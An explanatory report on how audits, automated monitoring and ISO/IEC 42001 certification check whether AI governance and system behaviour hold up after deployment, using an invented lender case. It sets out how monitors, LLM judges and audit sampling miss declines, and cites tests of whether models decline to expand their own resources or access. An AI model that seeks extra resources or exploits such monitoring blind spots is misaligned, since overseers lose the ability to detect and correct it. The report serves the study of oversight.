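# How audits and monitoring check whether AI governance is maintained over time

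## What would show that AI governance has been maintained?

AI governance is the set of rules, roles, controls and commitments by which an organisation manages the risks of its AI systems. A control is a measure that keeps a risk within bounds, such as human review, a test before release or a limit on who may use a tool. Customers, regulators and investors often want assurance about these arrangements, meaning evidence and judgement that justify confidence in a claim about a system or an organisation. They can get it from an audit, which is a structured comparison of evidence with stated criteria that ends in a conclusion. Usage of the two terms varies. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026), for example, uses "audit" only for examinations of the technology and "assurance" for wider reviews that also cover an organisation's processes, partly because "audit" sounds punitive.

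An AI system and the organisation responsible for it keep changing after an audit. Developers update the model, customers find new uses for it, experienced staff leave, and a team under pressure drops a step that takes too long. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes outside audits of the companies that build the most capable models, and warns that an accurate conclusion can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks. Testing before release has a similar limit. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), notes that such tests mostly take place in controlled settings, and that an AI system can respond differently to the same input. Showing that an organisation has maintained its governance therefore requires evidence from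 the period since the audit or launch.

### Three things that can decline

The system's behaviour can get worse even if nobody changes the model. A fraud detector trained on last year's fraud can miss this year's new schemes. Drift is a change after deployment in a system's inputs, or in the relation between inputs and correct outputs, and statisticians have many ways to test for it. The system itself can cause some of this change. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) point out in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* that users adapt to what a system gives them, and the results can feed back into its later behaviour.

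The controls and commitments around a system can lapse while the model works as well as ever. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) describes a language model that has a good benchmark score, but whose reviewers treat approval as a formality and whose monitor is nobody's responsibility. The benchmark score doesn't measure either problem. R-BED is a proposed method for linking evidence to deployment decisions, and Srivastava has not tested it on real systems, but this observation doesn't depend on the method. Commitments can lapse too. For example, a company that has promised to test every major release can avoid testing by calling its releases minor.

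The measures used to judge behaviour and controls can decline too. "Metric degradation" can mean either that a measured value gets worse or that the metric stops measuring what it was chosen to measure. A worsening value shows up on a chart, but a metric that no longer measures its target may stay flat. *Towards Assurance Closure in AI-Native Large-Scale Agile Software Development* (2026) lists some of the ways this second problem arises in software: a test no longer resembles real use, a simulation goes out of date, or a proof rests on an assumption about another component that has since changed. Participants in NIST's workshops on monitoring also raised Goodhart's law, the tendency of a statistical regularity to break down once somebody uses it for control. Many AI metrics are weak from the start because, as the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment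 in 2026* (2026) observes, it is very hard to build an evaluation that reliably measures what its makers intended.

### The assurance loop, with a lender as the example

Detecting a decline is only part of showing that AI governance has been maintained. *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)* (2026) describes assurance as a loop that runs from a regulation and a claim, through controls, evidence and an audit, back to the people who govern the system. Six steps are enough to compare regimes: criterion, evidence, threshold, finding, repair, and a check of the repair.

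In an invented example, a lender starts using a model in January to score loan applications and recommend approval or refusal. The model sometimes works from outdated income data, so the lender's policy requires a loan officer to review every recommended refusal before the lender tells the applicant. For three months officers do this, and they overturn about one refusal in 25. In April a backlog builds up, and a team leader starts marking each day's refusals as reviewed with one click. From then on nobody reads them. The model's accuracy, which the lender calculates every month, stays at 92 per cent all year.

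A lender can compare its model's predictions with outcomes only for the loans it has granted, because an applicant it turned down has no loan to repay or default on. The model's measured accuracy therefore leaves out the people it wrongly refused. This is an extreme case of a general difficulty that Rao and colleagues record, which is that the correct answers needed to score a system after deployment often arrive late, cost a lot or never arrive.

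The loop begins with a criterion, the requirement to judge against. Under ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international standard for the vocabulary of testing and certification, auditors define the requirements before they start so that they know what information to collect. The lender passes if the criterion is "the model predicts repayment accurately", but fails if it is "an officer examines every recommended refusal before the letter goes out". The choice of criterion was also at issue in a well-known dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly flagged Black defendants as high-risk more often than white defendants. Its developer replied that the scores were calibrated, meaning that a given score went with the same likelihood of reoffending in each group. Vadlamani and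 colleagues use the case to show that auditors can reach conflicting conclusions from the same data when nobody has settled the criterion.

The easiest evidence to collect at the lender is the "reviewed" field in its case software, which is ticked for every refusal in the year. But the tick has become weaker evidence. Until March it meant that an officer had read the file, and since April it has meant only that someone clicked a button. An auditor can test the ticks by drawing a sample of 25 refusals from each month, 300 in all, and checking how long an officer had each file open and whether the officer left a note. In this sample, 74 of the 75 files from January to March pass, and none of the 225 files from April to December do.

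A threshold defines when an organisation must act on such numbers. Suppose the lender must act if fewer than 95 per cent of refusals are reviewed in any month. The period matters as well as the percentage, because an average over a longer period would be slower to show a sudden lapse. Many organisations have no threshold. Participants in the NIST workshops asked whether anyone had established performance baselines, and called for specified deviations from those baselines to trigger a review or correction.

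Comparing evidence with a threshold produces a finding, and a recorded failure to meet a requirement is a nonconformity. Someone must receive the finding. *Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry* (2026) includes this in its definition of continuous assurance, a recurring process that collects evidence, detects failures or degradation, and sends the information to a responsible owner or administrator. Practice seems to lag behind this definition. One participant in the NIST workshops said it was unclear what the plan is once a monitor detects an anomaly.

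The owner then has to remediate the failure, which means repairing both the failure and its cause. The lender removes the button and assigns two more officers to the queue, because reminding all officers to read the files would leave the button and the backlog in place. It also reopens the refusals from April to December, because some of those applicants should have had a loan.

The last step is to check that the repair worked. A screenshot of the new software proves that the button is gone, but checking whether officers now read the files requires a new sample, drawn from the months after the repair and judged by the same criterion and threshold. Until someone has done this, the repair is unverified, whatever assurances the lender gives. If the new sample fails, the owner must look again for the cause.

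Throughout the year, the model worked as it had in January. Its accuracy score measured the model correctly but did not measure the review step, so good metrics do not prove that an organisation has maintained its governance.

### One moment, a period, or all the time

Whether an assessor would have caught the lender depends a good deal on timing and on which aspect of a control the assessor examines. *Deficiencies in Design, Implementation, or Operating Effectiveness*, by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, separates three aspects. A control's design is sound if the control would meet its objective when working as intended. A control is implemented if it exists and people have put it into use. Operating effectiveness is assessed over a period of time, and depends on whether people applied the control when they should have, how consistently they did so, and whether they had the competence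 and authority to apply it. In GAO's examples, which all concern cost estimates, an agency whose estimating policy leaves out risk analysis has a design deficiency. If the policy is sound but nobody has told the departments about it, the deficiency is in implementation. If the departments know about the policy but lack staff trained to carry it out, the deficiency is in operating effectiveness. The aspects build on one another, since a badly designed control cannot operate effectively even if people apply it faithfully.

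Accountants have long sold separate reports for these purposes. A SOC 1 report covers the controls of a company, such as a payroll firm, whose services affect its customers' financial reporting. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *What is SOC 1?* (2025), a Type 1 report examines the design of the controls at one point in time, and a Type 2 report examines their design and operating effectiveness over a period, typically six to 12 months. For a Type 2 report, the auditor samples real cases from the whole period. In the Cloud Security Alliance's example, the auditor takes a sample of employees who have left and checks the records to confirm that the company revoked their access.

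A point-in-time assessment in September that looked only at design would find a sensible written policy and a working review screen, so the lender would pass even though the failure was in its sixth month. An assessment covering the calendar year would find the failure, though probably not before the following January. Continuous monitoring could raise an alarm in April if someone had chosen to track reading times or the share of refusals that officers overturn, which fell from 4 per cent to zero. If it tracked only accuracy, it could run all year without raising an alert.

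Checks described as "continuous" also vary in timing, and some run on a schedule or after a change such as a model update. Brundage and colleagues would base the frequency of checks on the pace of change: yearly or half-yearly examination for slow-moving things like governance and safety culture, a review after each major event such as a release or an incident, and automated monitoring for whatever changes daily. They would also attach conditions to each conclusion, so that it lapses when those conditions no longer hold. Srivastava similarly proposes giving each piece of evidence an expiry date and a list of what it depends on. There is still no agreement on how much an AI system can change before an earlier conclusion no longer applies.

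### What different assessors can see

ISO/IEC defines conformity assessment as the demonstration that an object fulfils specified requirements, and it sorts assessors by their interest in the object. A first party provides the object or is the object. A second party has a user's interest in the object, as a purchaser does. A third party is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in the object. A consultant who carries out an internal audit on a company's behalf and under its control still counts as a first party. ISO/IEC's examples of second parties include regulators who protect consumers, although NIST lists government separately in its summary of the vocabulary.

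Writers on algorithm audits often use "second party" to mean an outside contractor hired by the audited company. Sasha Costanza-Chock, who co-wrote a 2022 study of AI auditors, used the term this way in Marketplace's *Algorithms can be biased, could auditors lend a hand?* and said that these contractors almost always sign non-disclosure agreements, while the independent auditors who do publish have the least access.

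Vadlamani and colleagues describe access in three grades. White-box access opens up the model's internals and training process, grey-box access gives a partial view under agreed conditions, and black-box access is limited to putting inputs in and looking at what comes out. They place internal teams at the white-box end, trusted third-party auditors in the grey middle, regulators somewhere between those two, and outside researchers and users at the black-box end. Applied to the lender, with ISO/IEC's meaning of the parties, the differences look like this:

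| Assessor | Likely view | What it reveals about the skipped reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Internal audit team (first party) | Model, logs, case files, staff | Everything, if the team looks; it answers to the management that let the backlog grow |
| Bank that buys the lender's loans (second party) | Whatever the contract grants, such as repayment figures | Nothing, because the figures are good |
| Independent auditor with an agreement (third party) | Policies, test methods, some records | The failure, if the agreement covers case files or interviews with officers |
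| Outside researcher without an agreement (third party) | Applications and refusal letters | Perhaps a pattern of odd refusals, without its cause |

Access to the model would not have helped any of them much. The useful evidence was time stamps and the recollections of a few officers. Brundage and colleagues include evidence of this kind, such as system logs, approval emails, request tickets and staff interviews, among the things a company may open to its auditors. An outsider's involvement also doesn't guarantee that anyone has verified a claim. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes assessments that mainly give a developer extra expertise or capacity during busy periods of testing in its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025).

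### Five questions for every regime

The existing ways of checking AI systems over time are automated monitoring, certification, product and sector regulation, annual audits required by law, repeated model evaluations, and audits of frontier AI developers (the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models). These methods developed separately and use different terms for similar things, but they can be compared using five questions. The lender could have answered most of these questions about its model's accuracy but hardly any about its review step.

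1. What do the assessors measure: the system's behaviour, the controls and commitments around it, or both?
2. How often do they measure it?
3. What counts as failure?
4. Who must repair the failure?
5. Who verifies the repair?

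## How can a monitor tell that an AI system has got worse?

Automated monitoring is the most frequent kind of check. Software records a system's inputs and outputs, computes statistics from them, and alerts someone when a statistic crosses a threshold. Monitoring mostly measures the system's behaviour, but an organisation can also use it to check a control, such as the lender's review step. How well it works depends on what has changed.

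### Drift and silent updates

Input drift is a change in the mix of cases a system receives. Suppose the lender starts advertising to students and gets more applicants with short credit histories. The right decision for any given applicant is the same as before, but more of the applicants are now of a kind that was rare in the model's training data. The lender can detect this from the applications alone, by comparing this month's with those from a reference period.

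Concept drift is a change in the relationship between inputs and correct answers. For example, if interest rates rise, borrowers may default more often than last year's borrowers with the same income and debts. The applications look the same, so the lender needs repayment records to detect the change directly.

The third kind of change comes from a supplier. A hosted model runs on its supplier's computers, and customers send it requests through an API, a connection between programs. The supplier can change what runs behind the API, deliberately or by mistake, without changing the model's name. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) lists possible substitutes: a smaller model from the same family, a quantised version (one that stores its numbers less precisely to save money), a fine-tuned version (one with extra training), or a different model. To detect a substitution, the customer has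 to send the same test questions repeatedly and compare the outputs. Comparing customers' inputs over time won't detect it, because the inputs haven't changed.

### The Population Stability Index

The Population Stability Index (PSI) is a common measure of input drift. An analyst divides a variable into bins, and compares each bin's share of live cases with its share in a reference period:

PSI = sum over bins of (live share − reference share) × ln(live share / reference share)

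Suppose the lender sorts applicants into three income bands:

| Income band | Reference share | Live share | Difference | ln(live / reference) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.2 | −0.511 | 0.102 |
| Middle | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| High | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.693 | 0.139 |

The total is about 0.24. Bins that shrink and bins that grow both add to the index, because the difference and the logarithm always have the same sign. According to *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), the standard measures in monitoring tools for language models are the PSI for categorical variables and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test for continuous ones. The KS test uses the largest gap between two cumulative distributions.

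A common rule of thumb is that a PSI above 0.2 indicates drift, so the lender would get an alert even though its model may be more accurate than before. If the model is right for 90 per cent of low-income applicants, 95 per cent of middle-income applicants and 99 per cent of high-income applicants, the shift raises its overall accuracy from 93.3 to 95.1 per cent, because the easy cases have become more common. Accuracy can also fall without triggering an alert. If the shares stay at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the PSI is zero, but accuracy in the low-income band could fall from 90 to 80 per cent, lowering overall accuracy to 88.3 per cent.

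In *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, Solozobov (2026) tested how much a monitor can learn from such statistics without the correct answers. The data were 1.37 million loans made between 2008 and 2018 on Lending Club, an American lending platform. Solozobov trained a simple model on the 2008 loans, left it unchanged, and calculated four statistics for each later year: the PSI of the model's scores, the PSI of its input features, the uncertainty of its predictions, and a KS comparison of its confidence. Each statistic above its threshold (0.25 for both PSIs) added a fixed weight to a composite score from 0 to 1.

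Lending Club's borrowers changed so much over the decade that the monitors raised alarms on the original data. The PSI of the features was already 0.51 in 2009. The composite score was rated "critical" in 2011, reached its maximum in 2012 and stayed there until 2018. Solozobov then added artificial noise to borrowers' income and debt figures. This changed the composite score only in 2011, because it was already at its maximum from 2012 onwards. The PSI of the features did rise, by as much as 1.84, but Solozobov could measure that rise only by comparing the altered data with the originals. A working lender couldn't make this comparison because it would have no unaltered copy of the same year's data.

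In another run, Solozobov imitated concept drift by flipping the recorded outcomes of up to a quarter of the loans while leaving the inputs unchanged. None of the four statistics moved, because none of them uses the outcomes. The run was therefore mainly a check on the software, but it also illustrates how many decisions could become wrong without these methods raising an alert.

The "critical" ratings are also hard to interpret, because none of the study's four evaluation measures is the model's accuracy. The ratings show that borrowers in 2012 differed from those in 2008, but not how many more mistakes the model made. Solozobov also calls the design a stress test, because a real lender would normally update its model at some point in ten years.

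### When correct answers arrive late or never

Solozobov puts the wait for correct answers at 30 to 180 days for fraud and 12 to 36 months for consumer loans. A monitor that waits for them can measure accuracy properly, but the result describes decisions made long ago. In the meantime, a team can use substitutes, each of which fails in its own way:

| Substitute | What it can reveal | When it fails |
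|---|---|---|
| The model's confidence | Cases the model finds unfamiliar | The model is confident and wrong |
| Disagreement between two models | A new pattern that affects the models differently | Both models make the same mistakes |
| Rates of rejection or manual review | A sudden change in how the system handles cases | The change is gradual and stays within the normal range |
| Early outcomes, such as a disputed payment | Some failures before the final result | The newest cases have no outcomes yet |
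| Answers predicted by another model | A rise in estimated errors | The other model drifts as well |

A more direct remedy is to have experts judge a random sample of recent cases. This costs more, and it works only where an expert can tell the right answer without waiting for the outcome. An expert can't tell from a loan file, for example, whether the applicant will repay. To learn about the applicants it would normally refuse, a lender would have to approve a small random share of them.

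### Noise and false alarms

Even when the correct answers are known, a small sample gives an uncertain result. Suppose the lender checks 400 cases and the model's true accuracy is 95 per cent. The standard error, which measures how much the result varies by chance, is the square root of 0.95 × 0.05 / 400, or about 1.1 percentage points. An unchanged model will score between about 93 and 97 per cent in 19 checks out of 20. If its true accuracy falls to 93 per cent, a test with the usual 5 per cent false-alarm rate will miss the fall more than half the time. The lender would need to check about 1,000 cases to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it.

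Checking more often raises the chance of a false alarm. If the lender runs 30 independent daily checks, each with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79 per cent. The lender could make each test strict enough to bring the chance over the whole month down to 5 per cent, but a daily check of 400 cases would then raise an alarm only for a measured fall of about 3.4 points or more.

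*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) examined what it describes as the usual industry method, which repeats an ordinary significance test on the most recent data every time a new observation arrives. The method raised a false alarm on 75 per cent of data streams in which nothing had changed. When Li introduced a change, 16 of the method's 60 detections came before the change.

Language models add noise because they can answer the same question differently each time. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, measured this by asking the same model every question twice. One set of 30 questions, each in six wordings, tested whether a model declines chances to expand its own resources or access. On this set, two rounds of answers from an unchanged model typically differed by about 3 points. The smallest change Kaplan could reliably detect was about 3 points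 for a model that gave the desired answer about 95 per cent of the time, and 6.5 to 11 points for models that gave it less often. Halving the smallest detectable change takes four times as many questions.

Some apparent drift comes from the test itself. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) found that every chatbot's scores for the same items differed more between days than between two runs on the same day. This is probably because the order of the items changed each day, while both runs on a given day used the same order.

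### Adding up weak evidence

A two-point fall is hard to detect in one week's sample, but it should show up in several weeks' samples taken together. The cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, is a standard way to combine them. Each week the lender measures how far accuracy is below normal, subtracts an allowance for ordinary variation, and adds the result to a running total, which can't go below zero. An alarm sounds when the total passes a threshold.

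Suppose normal accuracy is 95 per cent, the allowance is 1 point and the threshold is 3. After a fault, four weekly samples of 400 cases give 93, 93.5, 93 and 93 per cent. The shortfalls are 2, 1.5, 2 and 2 points. Subtracting the allowance from each and adding up the results gives a running total of 1, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5, so the alarm sounds in week four. None of the four results would have failed a weekly significance test. With a threshold of 2, the alarm would have sounded a week earlier, but a healthy system would also set it off more often. Any CUSUM chart will eventually raise a false alarm, and the designer chooses how long that should take on average.

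Anytime-valid tests limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often anyone looks at the results. Many of them work like a bet. The lender starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets that the error rate has risen from 5 to 7 per cent. Every wrong answer multiplies the stake by 0.07/0.05, or 1.4, and every right answer multiplies it by 0.93/0.95, or about 0.979. If the error rate is still 5 per cent, the stake stays at 1 on average, and by a theorem called Ville's inequality, the chance that it will ever reach 20 is at most 1 in 20. The lender can check the stake after every case and raise an alarm if it reaches 20.

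If the error rate is 7 per cent from the start, the stake takes roughly 800 cases to reach 20. A lender that wants a false-alarm chance of 1 per cent must wait for the stake to reach 100, which takes about 1,200 cases. Detection takes longer when the decline follows a long healthy period, because the stake usually shrinks during that period and has to recover before it can grow to 20. A CUSUM chart avoids this delay because its total cannot fall below zero, but it does not limit the chance of a false alarm over its lifetime.

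All these methods can miss a decline that affects only one group. Li simulated a fall in quality confined to a single topic. A monitor that pooled all topics never detected it, even when an expensive, more reliable check covered 30 per cent of cases. Monitoring each topic separately detected it with the same checking budget. However, separate monitoring requires a stricter threshold for each topic, because every extra test adds another chance of a false alarm.

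### Language models as judges

Most of what a chatbot writes has no answer key, and having people read all of it would be too slow and expensive. Many teams therefore ask a second language model, known as a judge, to score the output. The judge can make mistakes, and it can also change over time.

*Who judges the judges?* (Dussert, 2026) presents GOVLLM, an open-source system that uses judges to monitor a model's compliance while the model is in use. An operator chooses criteria such as data privacy or human oversight, gives each a weight and a minimum score, and assigns a judge to each. A person must approve a model before it enters service. If its scores later fall below the minimum, the system suspends it until someone has investigated. Unlike most monitors, GOVLLM specifies what happens after an alert.

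The judges are the system's weak part. Dussert tested four small models as judges on 49 prompts and responses with known answers, covering five criteria. Averaged over three question orders, the judges agreed with the known answers 51.5 to 69.1 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss. The worst judge's stated reasons clearly supported its scores in 92.7 per cent of cases, so consistency alone was no sign of accuracy. The best judge's agreement on data privacy fell by 25 points when Dussert changed the order of the questions. Assigning each criterion to the judge that did best on it raised agreement to 72.6 per cent, but this figure is probably too high, because Dussert picked the judges using the same cases that produced the score. With about ten cases per criterion, Dussert estimates margins of error of up to 30 points. Larger judges may do much better. Dussert has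 not yet tested the drift detection on production data, so the study is better evidence about small judges than about whether the system catches real decline.

A flawed judge can still help detect change. Kaplan points out that a judge's biases cancel in a comparison if they are the same before and after. A judge that rates every answer too generously will still give lower ratings when the answers get worse, unless it can't recognise the decline. But this works only if the judge stays the same, and many judges are hosted models that a supplier can update.

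Li uses "anchors", fixed examples that people have already scored. The current judge rescores one at regular intervals. A decline in the product can't affect the anchors, so if the gap between the judge's scores and the human scores changes, the judge must have changed. Li runs one anytime-valid test on the product and another on the anchors. If the anchor test raises an alarm first, or soon after the product test, the system attributes the change to the judge rather than the product.

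Li tested this with two real changes to a judge. When a different version of Google's Gemini replaced the original judge, the system correctly identified a change in the judge in all 60 runs. A Page–Hinkley detector, a relative of the CUSUM chart, kept to its false-alarm limit on the same anchor data but detected the change only 8 per cent of the time. When Li gave the judge stricter instructions, which made the product appear to decline, the system correctly attributed the decline to the judge in 110 of 120 runs, and in all 240 runs on a second dataset. If the product and the judge get worse at about the same time, however, the system reports only the change in the judge, so the team has to test the product again after fixing the judge.

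### Silent change in hosted models

A comparison of ChatGPT versions from March and June 2023 first drew wide attention to changes in hosted models, but those versions had different labels. More recent studies test whether a model changes while its label stays the same.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025). An endpoint is a model as one provider serves it at one address. Every hour, they sent each endpoint the letter "x" and asked for a single token (a word or part of a word), along with the probabilities the model had assigned to the most likely tokens. Because these probabilities vary a little even when nothing has changed, they compared one day's average with the next and flagged a change only if the difference was far outside the endpoint's usual range.

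The researchers found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, which anyone can download and users might expect to stay the same. None affected the 19 OpenAI endpoints. When the researchers asked some providers about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks AI did not answer, and Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to detect changes to a model without seeing its token probabilities. Only 23 per cent of the endpoints the team could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, reveal them. The method uses prompts on which two tokens are almost tied as the model's first choice, so that even a tiny change to the model breaks the tie. Chance can look like a broken tie, since three samples from a perfect tie will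 be identical a quarter of the time. The team therefore combined up to five prompts per endpoint and counted only changes that lasted at least four days. They monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found eight such changes. One matched a public notice from the provider Together AI, which had redirected requests for a small Mistral model to an entirely different, larger model. Hourly monitoring by this method would cost about 52 cents per endpoint per year.

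Neither method can tell whether the model got worse, because a harmless software update and a cheaper substitute model can set off the same alert. It's harder still to catch a provider that uses the substitute for only some requests. *API-TAIL* (2026) addresses this case. According to the paper, the main obstacle is that honest providers also run the same model in different ways. An auditor must allow for all of these differences before accusing a provider of substitution.

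Measuring behaviour is more informative about quality, but it costs more and the evidence is patchier. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) tested how ChatGPT responds to users with delusional ideas, and found that each of two models behaved very differently in mid-August and early October through the same API. The API and the chat interface also gave very different results, so a customer who monitors one can't assume much about the other. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compared a fixed version of Claude Sonnet 4.6 in June and August. At a low-effort setting, the model's reasoning text fell from 279 characters to none. One measure of bias roughly halved while another stayed at −0.273, so a monitor that tracked only the second would have reported no change.

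Some claims of silent change rest on much weaker evidence. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports that code from one model passed a test one day and failed it the next, which could easily be chance. In *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*, Liu (2026) reports that a GPT-4o judge produced a strong effect in May and none in June under the same dated model name, and attributes the difference to a silent update. But Liu reached the model through a reseller, and the strong effect returned in another run in late June. A fault at the reseller or in the experiment would explain these results as well as an update would.

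Announced updates need testing too. *The Moving Target* (2026) examined 40 score changes between successive versions of open models on benchmarks related to trustworthiness. Scores moved by 8 points on average, and nearly half of the changes were for the worse.

### How Anthropic missed its own regressions

A supplier that changes its AI system may not know that the change did harm. In August 2025, three bugs began to degrade the answers of Anthropic's Claude models. *A postmortem of three recent issues*, which the company published that September, explains that the first bug sent some requests to the wrong servers, initially 0.8 per cent of those to Claude Sonnet 4. Even if all those answers had been useless, overall accuracy would have fallen by less than a percentage point, which a check of 400 cases could not reliably detect. A routine change on August 29 increased the share of requests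 affected, which reached 16 per cent in the worst hour two days later. Anthropic fixed the routing on September 4, a month after the bug first appeared.

Anthropic acknowledged that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations, which missed the problems users were reporting. Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes, and privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. User complaints prompted the investigation. The company promised to run more sensitive evaluations continuously on its production systems.

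Anthropic had similar trouble the following spring, this time with changes to its products. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, describes three changes that made the company's coding tool worse but did not affect the API. In March, engineers lowered the default amount of reasoning to make the tool faster. Later that month, a bug began repeatedly deleting the model's earlier reasoning from some sessions. In April, the company added an instruction to keep answers short. Weeks of internal testing had found no problem with the instruction, but a broader set of evaluations later showed a 3 per cent drop on one test.

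Kaplan's experiments give another reason to retest a system when its reasoning settings change. Kaplan fine-tuned a small open model, with 9 billion parameters, on medical advice, three-quarters of it subtly harmful. With reasoning switched on, the model behaved almost exactly like a version trained only on good advice. With reasoning switched off, its rate of desired answers to the questions about self-interest was 30 points lower. Because the model was small and deliberately damaged, the size of the effect may not carry over to commercial systems. But a customer who tests only the default setting could miss a problem that appears when someone turns reasoning down to save money.

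Anthropic reversed the reasoning change on April 7, fixed the bug on April 10 and removed the instruction on April 20. It found the causes, made the repairs and announced that they had worked, and it mentioned no outside check in its account. A customer with a fixed set of test questions and results from before March could have rerun them to see whether the tool was back to normal.

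## How do certification standards check a system after its first approval?

A company that monitors its own AI system also decides what to do about the results. Under certification, an independent certifier compares the company's arrangements with a published standard, issues a certificate if they meet it, and can later withdraw it. The certificate's reliability a year or two later depends on how the certifier checks compliance in the meantime. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, auditors visit at intervals. A newer specification from ETSI, a European standards organisation, relies on software that tests an AI system against fixed limits, often daily or weekly, and updates its certification status after each test.

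### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

A management system is the set of policies, roles and routines an organisation uses to run part of its work. *New standard for firms certifying AI management systems*, from the British accountancy body ICAEW, lists policies and processes, responsibilities, risk management, evaluation and monitoring among the subjects of ISO/IEC 42001. To earn a certificate, the lender with the loan-scoring model would have to assess the model's risks, choose controls such as the officers' review of refusals, and carry out internal audits and management reviews. It would also need a "statement of applicability", a document that records which controls apply and defines the scope of the certificate.

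The certificate covers a company's management system, not the performance of its models. India's accreditation body, NABCB, assesses certifiers with a checklist, the *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), which reproduces the international rules. Under these rules, every certificate must state that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services, and a company may not put the certifier's mark on a product. A developer can therefore advertise a certified management system, but not a certified chatbot. A certification audit is also not an audit of legal compliance under the rules.

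Auditors can still consider performance indirectly, because they must determine whether the organisation has achieved the objectives it set for its AI management system. If the lender's objectives include 90 per cent accuracy, a fall to 80 per cent matters to the audit, but auditors have much less basis for assessing the fall if the objectives don't mention accuracy. They judge an organisation against both the standard and its own documented processes, so their findings depend a good deal on what it chose to document. The lender's policy would count against it, because officers skipped reviews that the policy requires.

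### Rules for the certifiers

BSI, the British standards body, reports that hundreds of UK firms offer AI assurance and that AI developers provide many of these services. It warns of a "wild west" of unchecked providers. BSI is a certifier, so it may benefit commercially from stricter rules, but customers still need a way to tell whether an audit was careful.

ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds AI-specific requirements to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems (ISO, 2025). Each auditor needs at least four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, at least one year of work related to AI systems, and 24 hours of audit training. The audit team as a whole must be able to trace signs of serious harm to people back to the part of the management system that failed. Lead auditors should have taken part in at least three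 ISO/IEC 42001 audits, but because experience is harder to find in a new field, they may count three audits of information security management instead until the end of 2027.

Other rules protect the certifier's independence. A certifier may not advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk, and may not carry out their internal audits. Its auditors can report a failure but must not suggest the cause or the remedy. But the client still pays the fees, and it may ask to withhold some material as confidential, including source code and raw data. The certifier must then decide whether it can do an adequate audit without that material, and must not go ahead if it can't.

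Auditors have little time. Sensiba's *Calculating Headcount for ISO/IEC 42001 Audits* gives ISO/IEC 42006's estimates of how long an audit takes. An organisation with 26 to 45 people working on AI needs six auditor-days if it only uses AI systems and 8.5 if it counts as an AI producer. With 126 to 175 people, it needs nine or 13. Six days is enough to interview staff and open some case files, but auditors have to cover the whole management system, so they won't spend all of that time on one control.

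### The three-year cycle

Certification starts with a two-stage audit. In stage 1, auditors examine the design of the management system, mainly from documents. In stage 2, they look for evidence that the organisation follows its own policies and procedures. A new management system has little history to examine yet. LRQA's *ISO 42001 Client Information Note*, a certifier's guide for its customers, requires evidence of at least one internal audit and one management review by stage 2. Auditors rely mostly on later visits to check whether the controls keep working.

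The certificate lasts three years. The certifier carries out surveillance audits in the first and second years and a recertification audit, again covering the whole management system, in the third. The first surveillance audit must take place within 12 months of the decision to certify. Certifiers can visit more often, and one of them, LRQA, normally visits every six months. European Accreditation, the association of Europe's accreditation bodies, advised in March 2019 that certifiers may set stricter requirements than one audit per calendar year, but not looser ones. It would treat a delay into the next year as exceptional, and possibly as grounds for suspending the client's certificate.

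Suppose the lender was certified in January, when it started using the model. Officers stopped reading the refusals in April. A surveillance audit on the latest permitted date would take place nine months later, and a visit on LRQA's usual schedule would be in July.

The auditors might still miss the failure. A surveillance audit must cover internal audits and management reviews, fixes for earlier nonconformities, complaints, progress towards objectives, operational control and any changes, but it need not cover the whole system. LRQA normally agrees on the themes with the client at the previous visit. If the July theme were incident reporting, the team might never open a refusal file, although complaints from rejected applicants could lead it to one. If the team did examine refusals, it would have to check more than the "reviewed" tick to find the failure.

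Because auditors check only a sample, they can also miss problems, as LRQA points out to its own clients. A small sample is enough to expose a total lapse like the lender's, but a partial lapse is harder to catch. If officers skipped one review in ten, a random sample of ten files would contain no skipped reviews about 35 per cent of the time. With 25 files, the chance falls to about 7 per cent.

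Between visits, certifiers depend largely on what clients tell them. A client must report without delay anything that may affect its ability to meet the standard. The rules give changes of ownership, key staff, scope and major processes as examples. They don't list model updates, so the client has to judge whether an update needs to be reported. A certifier can also audit at short notice or unannounced, for example to investigate a complaint.

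### From a finding to a suspended certificate

Auditors grade each nonconformity as major or minor. LRQA defines a major nonconformity as the absence of part of the management system, a failure to implement and maintain it, or a situation that raises significant doubt about whether the organisation can meet its policy, legal requirements or other commitments. A minor nonconformity is a weakness that hasn't yet significantly affected what the system can do. One missed review would probably be minor, while nine months of refusals that nobody read would almost certainly be major.

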